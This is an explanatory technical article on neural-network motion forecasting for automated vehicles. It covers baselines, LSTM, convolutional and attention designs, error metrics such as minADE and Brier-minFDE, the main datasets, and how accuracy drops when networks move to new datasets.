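# Neural networks that predict the motion of other road users, and why their accuracy drops on new datasets

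## The forecasting task, the data and the error measures

Motion forecasting, or trajectory prediction, is the task of estimating where the road users around a vehicle will be over the next few seconds. An automated vehicle's planning software needs these estimates to choose a path and speed that avoid collisions. Early forecasters extrapolated motion with hand-written physical rules. Over the past decade, neural networks that learn from recorded traffic have largely replaced them.

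Researchers mostly test these networks on held-out samples from the dataset used for training, and errors on these tests have fallen steadily. Errors usually grow on recordings from another dataset, city or set of sensors. The weight either result deserves depends on details that leaderboards leave out, such as the network's inputs and the number of predictions it is allowed.

### One car, one junction

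Suppose an automated vehicle is waiting at a junction while another car approaches at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The approaching car is 30 m from the junction, in a lane marked for going straight or turning left. The literature calls this car an agent, a term for any moving road user, including pedestrians, whose motion the system predicts. Perception software detects the agent in each sensor sweep and links the detections into a track, which is the sequence of the agent's past positions, often with its speed and heading.

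A forecaster takes the last few seconds of a road user's track, called the history, and predicts its positions over the next few seconds, called the horizon. In their survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) write the task as a function that maps the past states of all agents in the scene to their future positions and can also take inputs such as road geometry. At ten samples a second, two seconds of position, velocity and heading come to 100 numbers for one agent, and a six-second forecast is 60 positions.

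Inputs other than past tracks carry much of the information. A map gives lane centre lines, crosswalks and stop signs, and some datasets add the state of the traffic lights. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) measured how much each input helped one simple network in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, the paper that introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD). With one second of tracks alone, the network's average error on vehicles over eight seconds was 2.63 m for the best of six guesses. Adding the map reduced this to 1.54 m. Adding traffic lights to the map barely helped (1.52 m), while information about how agents affect one another brought the error down to 1.34 m. A map does not always help, though. In *Argoverse 2*, another dataset paper, Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) gave map information to a similar baseline, and its single-guess error at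 the end of six seconds rose from 8.28 to 12.71 m. They attributed this to the crude way the baseline used the map.

The form of the output matters most at junctions. Suppose a car is equally likely to go straight at constant speed or to brake and turn left into a side street. Its position is given in metres from where it is now, with x along its lane and y to its left. Six seconds later it will be at (60, 0) if it goes straight, or at about (35, 15) if it turns. A network that outputs one path and is trained to minimise squared error will predict the mean of the two, (47.5, 7.5). That point is off the road at the far corner of the junction, 14.6 m from either place where the car could be.

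The training worked as intended, since predicting the corner gives an expected squared error of 212.5 m², against 425 m² for predicting either real path. Measuring plain distance instead hardly helps, because the expected error is 14.6 m in both cases.

Modern forecasters return several paths, called modes, each with a probability. The number of modes is written K. If a car is equally likely to take either of two paths, a forecaster can return both as modes with probability one half each. A planner can act on this, for instance by waiting until the car commits to one path.

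### The baselines

The standard baselines need no training. Constant velocity assumes that the agent keeps doing what it is doing:

x(t + τ) = x(t) + τ · v(t)

Here x is position, v is the current velocity and τ is the time ahead. For the approaching car, the formula gives (60, 0), which is exactly right if the car goes straight and off by 29.2 m if it turns.

Measured velocity is noisy, and the noise grows with τ: half a metre per second of error becomes 3 m after six seconds. The Kalman filter deals with this by combining the measurements over time. It keeps a state s, here position and velocity, and repeats two steps:

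predict: s′ = F · s

correct: s = s′ + G · (z − H · s′)

F moves the position forward by velocity times the time step. H picks the position out of the state, so z − H · s′ is the gap between the measured position z and the expected one. The gain G, which the filter computes from the assumed noise in the sensor and in the motion, sets how much of that gap goes into the new state. After the last measurement, the filter repeats only the first step. With this F, the forecast is again a straight line, but with a smoother velocity. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024), a framework for running the same networks on several datasets, uses the filter to measure difficulty. The further the filter's endpoint lies from the true one, the less the future motion simply continued the past motion.

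These baselines do reasonably well over short horizons in ordinary traffic. On the first Argoverse dataset, with a three-second horizon, constant velocity had a final error of 7.89 m and beat a method that used a map to look up similar past tracks (8.12 m). On Argoverse 2, with a six-second horizon, its final error was 17.44 m. On WOMD, its average error for vehicles was 11.0 m, compared with 1.34 m for the best network in the dataset paper.

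That last gap overstates the network's advantage, because the network had six guesses and the baseline had one. Both datasets were also deliberately selected for difficult cases. The WOMD selection favours agents that do not hold a constant velocity, and Wilson and colleagues scored each track for unusual motion before choosing which to include. Ettinger and colleagues point out that vehicles in real traffic most commonly go straight at constant speed, so the straight-line baseline would do much better on a random stretch of road.

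### LSTM, convolution and attention

A neural network computes its output in many simple arithmetic steps, using adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs recorded scenes through the network, compares its predictions with what the agents did next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The recordings include the agents' later motion, so nobody has to label the correct answers by hand.

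An LSTM (long short-term memory) network processes a track one time step at a time and carries a memory, which is a list of numbers, between steps. At each step it computes three gates, each with a value between 0 and 1 for every entry of the memory. One gate sets how much of the old memory stays, another how much of the new measurement enters, and the last how much of the memory passes to the output. For the approaching car, some entry might build up as the speed drops over several steps, and a single noisy reading would not erase it. Entries acquire such roles through training, and the roles are seldom this clear.

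A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, perhaps three by three pixels, over an image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The weights are the same at every position, so a grid that responds to a lane edge in one corner responds to one anywhere in the image. When layers are stacked, later ones cover larger patches and can combine lane edges into the shape of a junction. Using these layers for forecasting requires first drawing the scene as a raster, an image from above that shows roads and agents as pixels.

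Attention works on a set of items instead of a grid. The items can be agents, or pieces of a vector map, which holds the road as points and line segments with labels. From each item the network computes a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. The weight that item i gives to item j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

w(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d) / (the same expression summed over all items j)

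where d is the length of the lists. The new description of item i is the sum of all the values, each times its weight. For the approaching car the weights might be 0.5 on the left-turn lane, 0.4 on a pedestrian at the crosswalk and 0.1 on a parked van. The pedestrian can be 40 m away and still count for more than the van next door. Networks made mostly of attention layers go by the name of transformers.

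Whichever of these parts a network uses, its last layer can output K paths at once, and training often corrects only the path closest to the one actually taken. Ettinger and colleagues trained their baselines this way with K = 6. This keeps the predicted paths from all drifting to the street corner, and it trains the network on nearly the same best-of-K error that the benchmarks use for scoring.

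### Counting the error

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared distance between agents' predicted and true positions at one moment. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9 m have a mean of 3 m but an RMSE of 4.6 m. RMSE also favours predicting the average of the possible positions, which can fall on the street corner when a car might either go straight or turn.

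Negative log-likelihood (NLL) suits networks that output a probability density over positions. It is −ln q, where q is the density the network assigned to the agent's actual position. Each tenfold drop in q adds 2.3 to the NLL, so a confident forecast in the wrong place gets a high NLL. NLL is not a distance, and its value changes with the unit of length, which makes it hard to compare across studies.

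Most benchmarks count in metres. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between predicted and true path averaged over the horizon, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at its last point:

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖ŝ(t) − s(t)‖, summed over t = 1 … T

FDE = ‖ŝ(T) − s(T)‖

with ŝ the predicted position, s the true one and T the number of time steps. For a forecast with K modes, minADE and minFDE are the ADE and FDE of whichever mode came out best. The reason for the minimum is that a recording holds only one future. If the car turned left, the mode that went straight was wrong only in hindsight, and an average over all modes would penalise the network for including it.

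The drawback of scoring only the closest guess is that spreading the guesses can greatly reduce the error. Suppose a car is certain to go straight but its speed is uncertain, so that after six seconds it is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 70 m ahead. The best single guess is 55 m, which is off by 7.5 m on average. With six guesses, at 42.5 m, 47.5 m and so on up to 67.5 m, the closest is off by 1.25 m on average. The error is one sixth as large, although both forecasts are based on the same information, that the car will be between 40 and 70 m ahead.

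Allowing several guesses also lowers the measured error of real networks. On Argoverse 2, Wilson and colleagues found that WIMP, an attention network, had a final error of 7.71 m with one guess and 2.90 m with the best of six. The constant-velocity model's error was 17.44 m, a little over twice WIMP's error with one guess and six times its error with the best of six. Only the first ratio compares the models on equal terms, and the second is misleading unless K is stated. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE on WOMD kept improving as they allowed more guesses, and called the improvement artificial.

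Miss rate is the share of agents for which no mode ended within a set distance of the truth, normally 2 m. In the example with the uncertain speed, it too falls when more guesses are allowed, from 87% with one to 20% with six. WOMD uses a looser threshold that depends on the agent's speed and sets separate limits across and along the road, because predicting the wrong lane is a worse mistake than predicting the wrong speed. At eight seconds the limits are 3 m sideways and 6 m along the road for agents at 11 m/s or faster, and half that for very slow ones. For the car at 10 m/s they are about 2.8 and 5.7 m, so a forecast that ends 5 m too far along the correct lane counts as a hit, although it would be a miss under the 2 m threshold.

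Brier-minFDE, which ranks entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard, brings the probabilities in:

Brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

where p is the probability that the network gave to its best mode. With a minFDE of 1.2 m and p = 0.4, the penalty is 0.6² = 0.36 and the score 1.56. With p = 0.9 the score would be 1.21. The sum of a length and a pure number is odd, but it can change who wins. In December 2022 an entry called GANet had the lowest minFDE on that leaderboard, 1.34 m, and BANet, at 1.36 m, still ranked first with a Brier-minFDE of 1.92 against 1.96. Subtraction gives BANet's average penalty, 0.56. Six modes with equal probabilities would have cost 0.69, so the winner's probabilities were only somewhat better than no ranking at all. Part of that is unavoidable, since drivers' choices really are uncertain. The penalty can never exceed 1, and once distance errors reach several metres,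 as they often do on unfamiliar data, it hardly registers.

Mean average precision (mAP), which Ettinger and colleagues borrowed from object detection, penalizes wide guessing more heavily. The scorer ranks the predicted modes for all agents by confidence and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of modes so far that were hits, and recall is the share of agents that already have a hit. Only one hit per agent counts, and surplus modes are false alarms. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision. The scorer calculates this separately for eight shapes of path, including left turns, U-turns and standing still, and takes the mean, so that the many straight paths don't outweigh the few U-turns. In Ettinger and colleagues' test, mAP stopped improving at three modes per agent for the three- and five-second horizons, and at six for eight seconds.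 According to *MotionLM* (2023), a paper on a forecaster built like a language model, the standard WOMD challenge asks for six paths with likelihoods per agent and ranks entries by soft mAP, a variant that doesn't penalize surplus hits, with miss rate as the secondary measure.

These scores evaluate each agent separately, so the best mode for a car may be a left turn while the best mode for a pedestrian is to cross the same street at the same moment. WOMD therefore has a second challenge, in which networks predict joint futures for two interacting agents and the minimum is taken over whole pairs of trajectories. The network with an error of 1.34 m for vehicles on the standard test had an error of 2.42 m on the joint one, partly because the scenes are harder.

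### Where the recordings come from

*Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (Westny, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026) groups 24 datasets by whether the tracks were obtained from fixed cameras, drones or instrumented vehicles.

| Dataset | Place | Recording method | Size | History | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (highway part) | Emeryville and Los Angeles, US | Fixed cameras on tall buildings | 1.5 h, 9,206 vehicles | Each study chooses | Each study chooses |
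| highD | Six motorway sites near Cologne, Germany | Drone | 16.5 h, 110,000 vehicles | Each study chooses | Each study chooses |
| INTERACTION | US, China, Germany, Bulgaria | Drones, some fixed traffic cameras | 16.5 h, 40,000 vehicles | Varies | 3 s |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | Instrumented cars | 5.5 h, 1,000 scenes | 2 s | 6 s |
| Argoverse 2 | Six US cities | Instrumented cars | 763 h, 250,000 scenarios | 5 s | 6 s |
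| WOMD | Six US cities | Instrumented cars | 574 h, 104,000 segments | 1 s | 8 s |

The US Department of Transportation recorded NGSIM in 2005 and 2006 for traffic simulation. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, found that its bounding boxes rarely match the vehicles. They also found impossible accelerations, and apparent collisions where the tracker had put cars driving side by side into the same lane. For their own dataset, they filmed from a drone hovering beside the motorway and located each vehicle to within about 3 cm. From above, vehicles do not block one another from view, and drivers do not notice the camera. But the researchers flew the drone only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and it filmed about 420 m of road at a time.

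Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *INTERACTION Dataset*, filmed traffic at a few busy roundabouts, merges and junctions. A single junction in the US supplied 10,518 of the vehicles. Recordings of thousands of cars at one junction show the range of choices drivers make there, whereas a recording of one car shows only the choice that driver made. However, the dataset covers about 2 km of distinct road, compared with 2,220 km in Argoverse 2.

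Instrumented cars record traffic as they drive, but their sensors miss anything hidden behind a truck. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) had the scenes in *nuScenes* labelled by hand twice a second, while WOMD and Argoverse 2 have ten samples a second. Some nuScenes scenes also come from Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. Ettinger and colleagues produced WOMD's tracks after the drives, with software that could use later frames to correct earlier ones. A vehicle can't do this while driving, so a network trained and tested on these tracks gets cleaner input than it would on the road.

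### In-distribution and cross-dataset tests

An in-distribution test evaluates a network on held-out samples from the dataset it was trained on. Argoverse 2 splits its scenarios at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and test. WOMD splits by recording date and vehicle. In both datasets the test scenes are new, but the cities, sensors, labelling software and selection rules are the same as in training, and the same junction can appear in both the training and test sets. A good score shows that the network can handle other scenes from the same dataset.

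A cross-dataset test evaluates a network on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. If the network gets no further training on the new dataset, this is called zero-shot transfer. Westny and colleagues tested it on all 552 ordered pairs of their 24 datasets. The data formats must be matched first, because a network that expects one second of history cannot make much use of five. Feng and colleagues cut all their data to two seconds of history and a six-second prediction horizon, and used the same spacing between map points throughout. Westny and colleagues scored only the first three seconds of each prediction. The figures from the two studies are therefore not comparable with each other or with the official leaderboards.

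An error that grows on the new dataset does not yet show that the network transfers badly, because the new dataset may simply be harder. Let E(A, B) be the error of a design that trained on dataset A and took its test on B. The transfer loss is

E(A, B) − E(B, B)

that is, the error on the new dataset minus the error there of the same design after training on that dataset. Suppose a network has an error of 1.5 m at home on A and 3.0 m on B, and the same design trained on B manages 2.6 m on B. Its error has doubled, but the transfer loss is only 0.4 m, and the other 1.1 m is the difference in difficulty. Some studies report only the home score E(A, A) for comparison, and their figures mix the two. The definition has a weakness of its own when B is small. A design that trained on a few thousand scenes from B may do poorly even at home, and then a network from a much larger dataset can have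 a transfer loss near zero, or below it, without being any good on B.

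## LSTM networks that predict vehicles from their tracks

On a highway, the lanes run parallel, traffic on each side moves in one direction, and much of what a driver does next depends on the surrounding cars. A model can therefore predict vehicles' motion from their tracks without a map. LSTM networks that predict motion from tracks appeared for pedestrians in 2016 and for highway traffic soon afterwards.

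An LSTM keeps two lists of numbers for each track: the memory c, and the hidden state h, which is the list that the rest of the network reads. At each time step it takes the new measurement x(t), such as a position, and the previous hidden state, and computes its three gates and a candidate m(t) for writing into the memory:

keep gate: f(t) = σ(A₁ · x(t) + B₁ · h(t − 1) + b₁)

write gate: i(t) = σ(A₂ · x(t) + B₂ · h(t − 1) + b₂)

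output gate: o(t) = σ(A₃ · x(t) + B₃ · h(t − 1) + b₃)

candidate: m(t) = tanh(A₄ · x(t) + B₄ · h(t − 1) + b₄)

new memory: c(t) = f(t) ∘ c(t − 1) + i(t) ∘ m(t)

new hidden state: h(t) = o(t) ∘ tanh(c(t))

Every A, B and b is a set of weights that stays the same at every time step. The function σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, tanh maps it into −1 to 1, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

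Suppose one memory entry registers braking. Its gates are f = 0.95 and i = 0.2 at every step, and m = 1 whenever the speed has just dropped. Starting from zero, the entry reaches 0.2 after one such step and 0.90 after five. A single contrary reading, with m = −1, then lowers it only to 0.66. The keep gate f also determines how far back the memory reaches. Over 15 steps, which is three seconds at five samples a second, an entry with f = 0.95 keeps 46% of its starting value, and one with f = 0.5 keeps almost nothing.

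Most track forecasters use two LSTMs, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the track history, and its last hidden state is a fixed-length summary. The decoder takes this summary and runs once for each future time step, and a final layer turns each of its hidden states into a predicted position. In some versions, each predicted position is also the decoder's next input, so an early error carries over into all later steps.

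### Social LSTM

An encoder that reads one track has no information about anybody else. Alahi, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Social LSTM*, solved this for pedestrians in crowds. They ran one LSTM per person, all with the same weights, and fed each one the hidden states of the people nearby. The number of neighbours varies, however, while a network layer needs an input of fixed size. Their solution, social pooling, lays a square grid over the ground around person i and adds up the hidden states of everybody in the same cell:

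H_i(m, n) = Σ h_j(t − 1), summed over the neighbours j in cell (m, n)

Another layer compresses H_i into a shorter list. This list and person i's position together form the input for step t. Each neighbour's state reflects that neighbour's surroundings, so information about a distant person can pass through the crowd over several steps.

For each time step, the network outputs a bivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped probability density over the ground. Its five parameters are the mean position in x and y, the spread in each direction, and the correlation between x and y. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the true positions. In a test, the same LSTM takes 8 observed positions (3.2 s) and predicts the next 12 (4.8 s), using its own predictions as input in place of measurements.

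Alahi and colleagues trained on four of five pedestrian recordings and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each recording. The average final error was 0.97 for a Kalman filter, 0.98 for an LSTM without pooling and 0.61 for an LSTM with social pooling. The plain LSTM followed curved paths better than the filter but was no more accurate by the end of the forecast, so the improvement came from pooling information about neighbours. However, the social force model, a hand-written model of attraction and repulsion between pedestrians, did about as well, with a final error of 0.60. A simpler network that pooled only the neighbours' positions, without their hidden states, reached 0.64, so most of the benefit came from those positions.

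### Convolutional social pooling

Deo and Trivedi (2018), in *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, adapted this design to highways. They centered the coordinates on the car whose motion they predicted, with one axis along the road, so the inputs are the same whether the tracks come from an overhead camera or a vehicle's own sensors. The inputs are three seconds of positions for that car and for every car within 90 feet (27 m) ahead or behind, in the same lane or the lanes next to it.

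An LSTM encoder with a hidden state of 64 numbers processes each of these tracks. It uses the same weights for every car, so each entry of the hidden state has the same meaning across cars, and later layers can compare cars directly.

The neighbours' final hidden states then go into a grid of 13 rows and 3 columns around the predicted car. Each column is a lane, and each row is 15 feet (4.6 m) long, roughly the length of a car. This gives a block of 13 × 3 × 64 numbers, like a tiny image with 64 colour channels, with zeros wherever there is no car.

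Alahi and colleagues had passed their grid to a fully connected layer, which has separate weights for each cell. Deo and Trivedi objected that if no training example has a car in a certain cell, the weights for that cell aren't trained to handle one, even if many examples have a car in the next cell. They used two convolutional layers instead, which apply the same weights across the grid. A max-pooling layer then keeps only the largest value in each small block of cells, so moving a car one cell forward changes the output little. The network joins this output to a 32-number summary of the predicted car's own motion.

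Deo and Trivedi defined six manoeuvre classes to represent different possible futures, combining three sideways options (keep lane, change left, change right) with two lengthwise ones (normal driving, braking). Simple rules can label the recordings automatically. A car counts as changing lanes from four seconds before it crosses the lane line to four seconds after, and as braking if its average speed over the next five seconds is below 80% of its current speed.

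The network estimates the sideways and lengthwise probabilities separately and multiplies them, which has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. If a driver closing in on a slow truck is equally likely to brake in the same lane or pull out to the left without braking, the correct marginal probabilities are one half for each lane option and one half for braking. Multiplying them gives a probability of one quarter to each of the four combinations, including staying in the lane without braking and hitting the truck.

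The decoder, an LSTM with a 128-number state, runs once per manoeuvre. Its input is the encoding of the scene plus a code for the manoeuvre, and its output is a bivariate Gaussian for each future step. The full forecast is the weighted sum

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | m, X) · P(m | X), summed over the six manoeuvres m

where X stands for the input tracks and Y for the future path. A recording contains only one manoeuvre, which we can call m*, and training minimises

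−ln P(Y | m*, X) − ln P(m* | X)

The first term corrects the path predicted for m*, and the second raises the probability of m*. Training corrects the path that matches the label, rather than the path closest to the true one, so every mode keeps a fixed meaning.

### The NGSIM test

Deo and Trivedi tested the network on the US-101 and I-80 recordings from NGSIM, using three seconds of history to predict the next five seconds. For the version with manoeuvres, they computed RMSE from the most probable path.

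| Model | RMSE at 1 s (m) | RMSE at 3 s (m) | RMSE at 5 s (m) | NLL at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity (Kalman filter) | 0.73 | 3.13 | 6.68 | 7.76 |
| Plain LSTM | 0.68 | 2.91 | 6.27 | 4.99 |
| LSTM, fully connected pooling | 0.65 | 2.16 | 4.55 | 4.54 |
| LSTM, convolutional pooling | 0.61 | 2.09 | 4.37 | 4.51 |
| LSTM, convolutional pooling and manoeuvres | 0.62 | 2.13 | 4.52 | 4.22 |

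The plain LSTM's error at five seconds was only 6% lower than that of the constant-velocity model. Adding information about neighbours reduced the error by another 27%, and replacing the fully connected layer with convolutions reduced it by a further 4%. As with pedestrians, information about neighbours mattered much more than the choice of network for processing a single track.

Adding manoeuvres made RMSE slightly worse but likelihood clearly better. To see how both can happen, suppose a car will stay in its lane with probability 0.6 or move one lane over, 3.7 m to the side, with probability 0.4, and its exact position varies by about 0.5 m in either case. A network that outputs one bell curve does best by centring it 1.5 m to the side, almost on the lane marking, which gives an RMSE of 1.9 m. A network that outputs two curves is scored on the likelier one, which is wrong 40% of the time,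 and its RMSE is 2.4 m. But the single curve must be wide enough to cover both lanes, so its average NLL is 2.05, against 1.40 for the two narrow curves with the right weights. Deo and Trivedi also attribute part of the higher RMSE to manoeuvres that the network classified wrongly.

Later work supports the gain from modelling neighbouring vehicles better than it supports the ranking of pooling methods. *Maneuver-Aware Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Hasan, Solernou and colleagues, 2021) compared three pooling methods using the same code and the same NGSIM tracks. With a manoeuvre module, convolutional pooling no longer had an advantage. The errors at five seconds were 3.83 m for fully connected pooling, 3.87 m for convolutional pooling and 3.84 m for the pooling from Social GAN, a pedestrian forecaster that needs no grid. The manoeuvre module also lowered RMSE in this test, from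 4.11 to 3.87 m for the convolutional version, possibly because it used three lengthwise classes (slowing down, constant speed, speeding up), which narrow down the future position more than two.

In *A Multi-Modal States based Vehicle Descriptor and Dilated Convolutional Social Pooling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) removed the max-pooling layer because it keeps the largest value in each block but not which cell it came from, and each cell is a car length long. They used dilated convolutions instead, which skip cells so that a 3 by 3 set of weights covers an area of 5 by 5 cells. They also added speed, acceleration, heading, lane and vehicle size to the inputs, and reported lower errors on NGSIM than earlier networks.

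### Removing grid positions from the training data

Deo and Trivedi argued that convolutions would cope better with unfamiliar arrangements of cars, and they tested this directly. They deleted examples with a car at an odd-numbered position in the predicted car's own lane from the training set, and those with a car at an even-numbered position from the test set. No arrangement of cars in that lane could then occur in both sets, but very similar ones did, with cars one length further forward or back. The fully connected network's error rose almost to that of the plain LSTM, so its information about neighbours was now nearly useless. The convolutional network's error rose less.

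This early controlled test of generalisation changed one thing and kept the road, cameras and drivers the same. It shows that a design can score well on an ordinary test and still depend on training with almost exactly the same arrangement. On the ordinary test, the two designs were only 4% apart. The experiment covers only a mild kind of novelty, because every arrangement left out of training lay between two that were included.

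The main NGSIM test differed even less from the training data. Its test set was a quarter of the tracks from each of six 15-minute recordings, and the training tracks came from the same recordings. Every test car therefore drove on a road the network had trained on, during the same 15 minutes and often in the same traffic jam. Hasan and colleagues drew their three sets at random from the same two roads, so a test car may have been following a training car. An earlier paper, *An LSTM Network for Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2018), used all of US-101 and reached a sideways error of about 0.7 m when predicting ten seconds ahead. It listed other highways as a subject for future research.

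### Moving highway models to other highways

Part of any change in error between highways comes from the data. *Vehicle trajectory prediction in top-view image sequences based on deep learning method* (2021) lists results for the same LSTM designs on highD, the German drone recordings. RMSE at five seconds was 3.41 m with fully connected pooling, 3.27 m with convolutional pooling and 3.31 m with manoeuvres, each about 1.1 to 1.2 m lower than Deo and Trivedi's figures on NGSIM. *DsMCL* (2020), a paper on training multimodal forecasters, also found lower errors on highD for every method, and suggested that the data were cleaner and the motion simpler. So even an LSTM that transferred perfectly from highD to NGSIM would probably have a higher error there. How much higher is uncertain, since Hasan and colleagues' NGSIM errors were only about half a metre above the highD ones.

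In *A Kinematic Model for Trajectory Prediction in General Highway Scenarios*, Anderson, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2021) trained and tested networks on different roads within the same dataset. They trained on I-80 and tested on US-101, then did the reverse, and did the same with the six highD sites, split into two groups of three. They compared the networks with constant velocity and with their own kinematic model, which combines simple formulas for following a car and changing lanes, weighted by how well they fit the observed history.

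| Method | RMSE at 5 s, NGSIM (m) | RMSE at 5 s, highD (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.64 | 6.22 |
| Social LSTM | 9.86 | 7.09 |
| Social GAN | 7.08 | 12.57 |
| MATF (tensor fusion network) | 6.48 | 8.76 |
| Kinematic model | 7.97 | 4.04 |

Social LSTM had a higher RMSE than constant velocity on both datasets, and on highD all three networks did. This is weaker evidence against the networks than it appears, because Anderson and colleagues drew 100 sample paths from each network and averaged the squared errors over all of them. A network that spreads its forecasts widely therefore gets a high RMSE even if their mean is accurate. Measured by plain distance, Social LSTM was slightly better than constant velocity on highD (4.87 against 5.04 m). The study reports no scores for the same networks on roads they had trained on, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy they lost on new ones.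 It does show that networks which beat constant velocity in their original papers can lose to it on a road a few hundred kilometres away, or in another part of the same region, at least by RMSE.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (*SSP-DMGTimeNet*, 2026) tested models trained on highD on NGSIM, with no further training. The models had a narrower task, which was to use five seconds of motion for five cars in a row to predict motion along the lane over the next three seconds. The table gives the mean absolute error of the predicted speed in m/s. The two hand-written models at the bottom compute a driver's acceleration from a few quantities, such as speed and distance to the car ahead.

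| Model | highD | NGSIM US-101 | NGSIM I-80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with neighbour inputs | 0.10 | 3.34 | 3.72 |
| Transformer | 0.16 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| Plain LSTM | 0.21 | 2.33 | 2.15 |
| SSP-DMGTimeNet | 0.35 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Optimal Velocity Model | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The best model on highD was the worst on NGSIM, where its error was more than 30 times as large, and both hand-written models beat every network. Wang and colleagues trained no network on NGSIM, so the table compares each model's error there only with its own error on highD. The hand-written models give a rough idea of how much of the increase comes from harder data. Their errors rose by 0.1 to 0.4 m/s, while those of the two LSTMs rose by 2 to 3.6 m/s, so most of the LSTMs' increase must come from something else.

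The networks' inputs are a likely cause of the drop in accuracy. They included each car's absolute position along the road, which isn't comparable between roads. Wang and colleagues also kept the input scaling that suited highD, where traffic mostly flows freely, although NGSIM contains dense and sometimes stop-and-go traffic. Speeds there could fall outside the range the networks had trained on. Deo and Trivedi's grid is instead limited in fast traffic. It ends at about 27 m, but at 120 km/h a car two seconds ahead is 67 m away.

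SSP-DMGTimeNet's training penalises forecasts in which a braking wave grows from one car to the next, and the model produced such growth in only about 4% of the NGSIM windows. The human drivers in the recordings amplified the waves in more than 98% of the windows where the leading car's speed varied noticeably. Damping the waves may be useful for designing cruise control, but it makes the model's forecasts of human traffic systematically wrong.

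De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025), in *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer*, used drone recordings of highways in Germany (exiD) and Hong Kong. Hong Kong drives on the left, so they mirrored its tracks. They ran all four combinations of training and test data, so a transfer loss can be calculated. Their network used attention instead of recurrent units, and predicted whether a car would change lanes to the left or right within four seconds, or stay in its lane.

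| Trained on | Accuracy on exiD | Accuracy on Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| exiD | 85.4% | 71.9% |
| Hong Kong | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| Both | 86.3% | 76.0% |

The abstract highlights the 13.5-point drop, from 85.4% to 71.9%, when the network trained in Germany was tested in Hong Kong. But a network trained in Hong Kong reached only 75.6% there, so the transfer accounts for 3.7 points of the drop, and the rest is due to the Hong Kong data being harder to predict. The network trained in Hong Kong scored 3.5 points lower in Germany than the one trained there, though it still scored higher in Germany than in Hong Kong.

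De Cristofaro and colleagues suspected that different speeds caused the loss of accuracy, so they repeated the experiment using only cars travelling at 20 to 30 m/s. The loss fell to 0.8 points in Hong Kong but rose to 7.4 in Germany, and they concluded that speed was not the explanation. It is hard to say how much of this change is noise, because the filter left fewer examples and they report only one figure for each combination.

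Two other studies provide little evidence about transfer because their networks were inaccurate to begin with. *Cross-Domain Transfer Learning using Attention Latent Features for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction* (Loh, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared several networks on I-80 and US-101. Average errors were 5 to 14% higher on US-101, but the LSTM was already off by 6.2 m at the first predicted step.

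*Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (Laughter, 2026) trained an LSTM encoder with attention layers on unfiltered NGSIM data and tested it on an expressway in Nanjing. Further training on about 729 tracks from a neighbouring site cut the average error over three seconds from 10.8 to 2.5 m. But on NGSIM itself, the average error over the first second was 17.4 m. Predicting that every car stands still would give an error that large only if the cars were driving at over 110 km/h, and the NGSIM roads were congested. The improvement in Nanjing therefore shows mainly that the network learned something from the Chinese data.

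Highways are still the easier case for transfer. Westny and colleagues compared 24 datasets and found fairly low errors when they trained networks on one highway dataset and tested them on another. They also found that networks transferred much less well from cities to highways than from highways to cities.

### Recurrent units in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build on LSTMs when the input is a few tracks. *X-TRACK* (2025) applies an extended LSTM to highD and NGSIM. It balances its data between lane changes and lane keeping, which leaves 2,337 NGSIM scenarios, so its errors are not comparable with those from the full recordings. For pedestrians, *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) adds training to avoid collisions, because the original network sometimes predicts that people will walk into each other. Laughter's network encodes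 each track with an LSTM and models the interactions with attention layers. LSTMs also serve as baselines, as in Wang and colleagues' tests and in *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (2025), which compares an LSTM with a convolutional network and a transformer on highD.

Deo and Trivedi described their network's reliance on tracks alone as a limitation and proposed adding visual and map information. Networks need this information at junctions because a grid with one column per lane cannot describe roads that cross. Researchers working on city traffic therefore began to draw the road as an image and use it as input to their networks.

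## Convolutional networks that predict from a drawn map

A road map is a list of shapes, such as polygons for the road surface and lines for the lane centres, but a convolutional network needs a fixed-size grid of numbers. In 2018, researchers at Uber's self-driving division converted the map into such a grid by drawing each vehicle's surroundings as a small colour picture. Networks designed for photographs could then process traffic scenes with few changes.

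### Drawing the scene

The procedure comes from Djuric, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty-aware Short-term Motion Prediction of Traffic Actors for Autonomous Driving*. Their program draws the map in layers, starting with large shapes such as the road surface and finishing with lanes and a box for each vehicle. They chose most colours by hand, but a lane's colour depends on its direction relative to the agent, so lanes running in opposite directions have opposite colours on the colour wheel, such as red and cyan. The agent is red and other vehicles are yellow. The program rotates the picture so that the agent always faces up.

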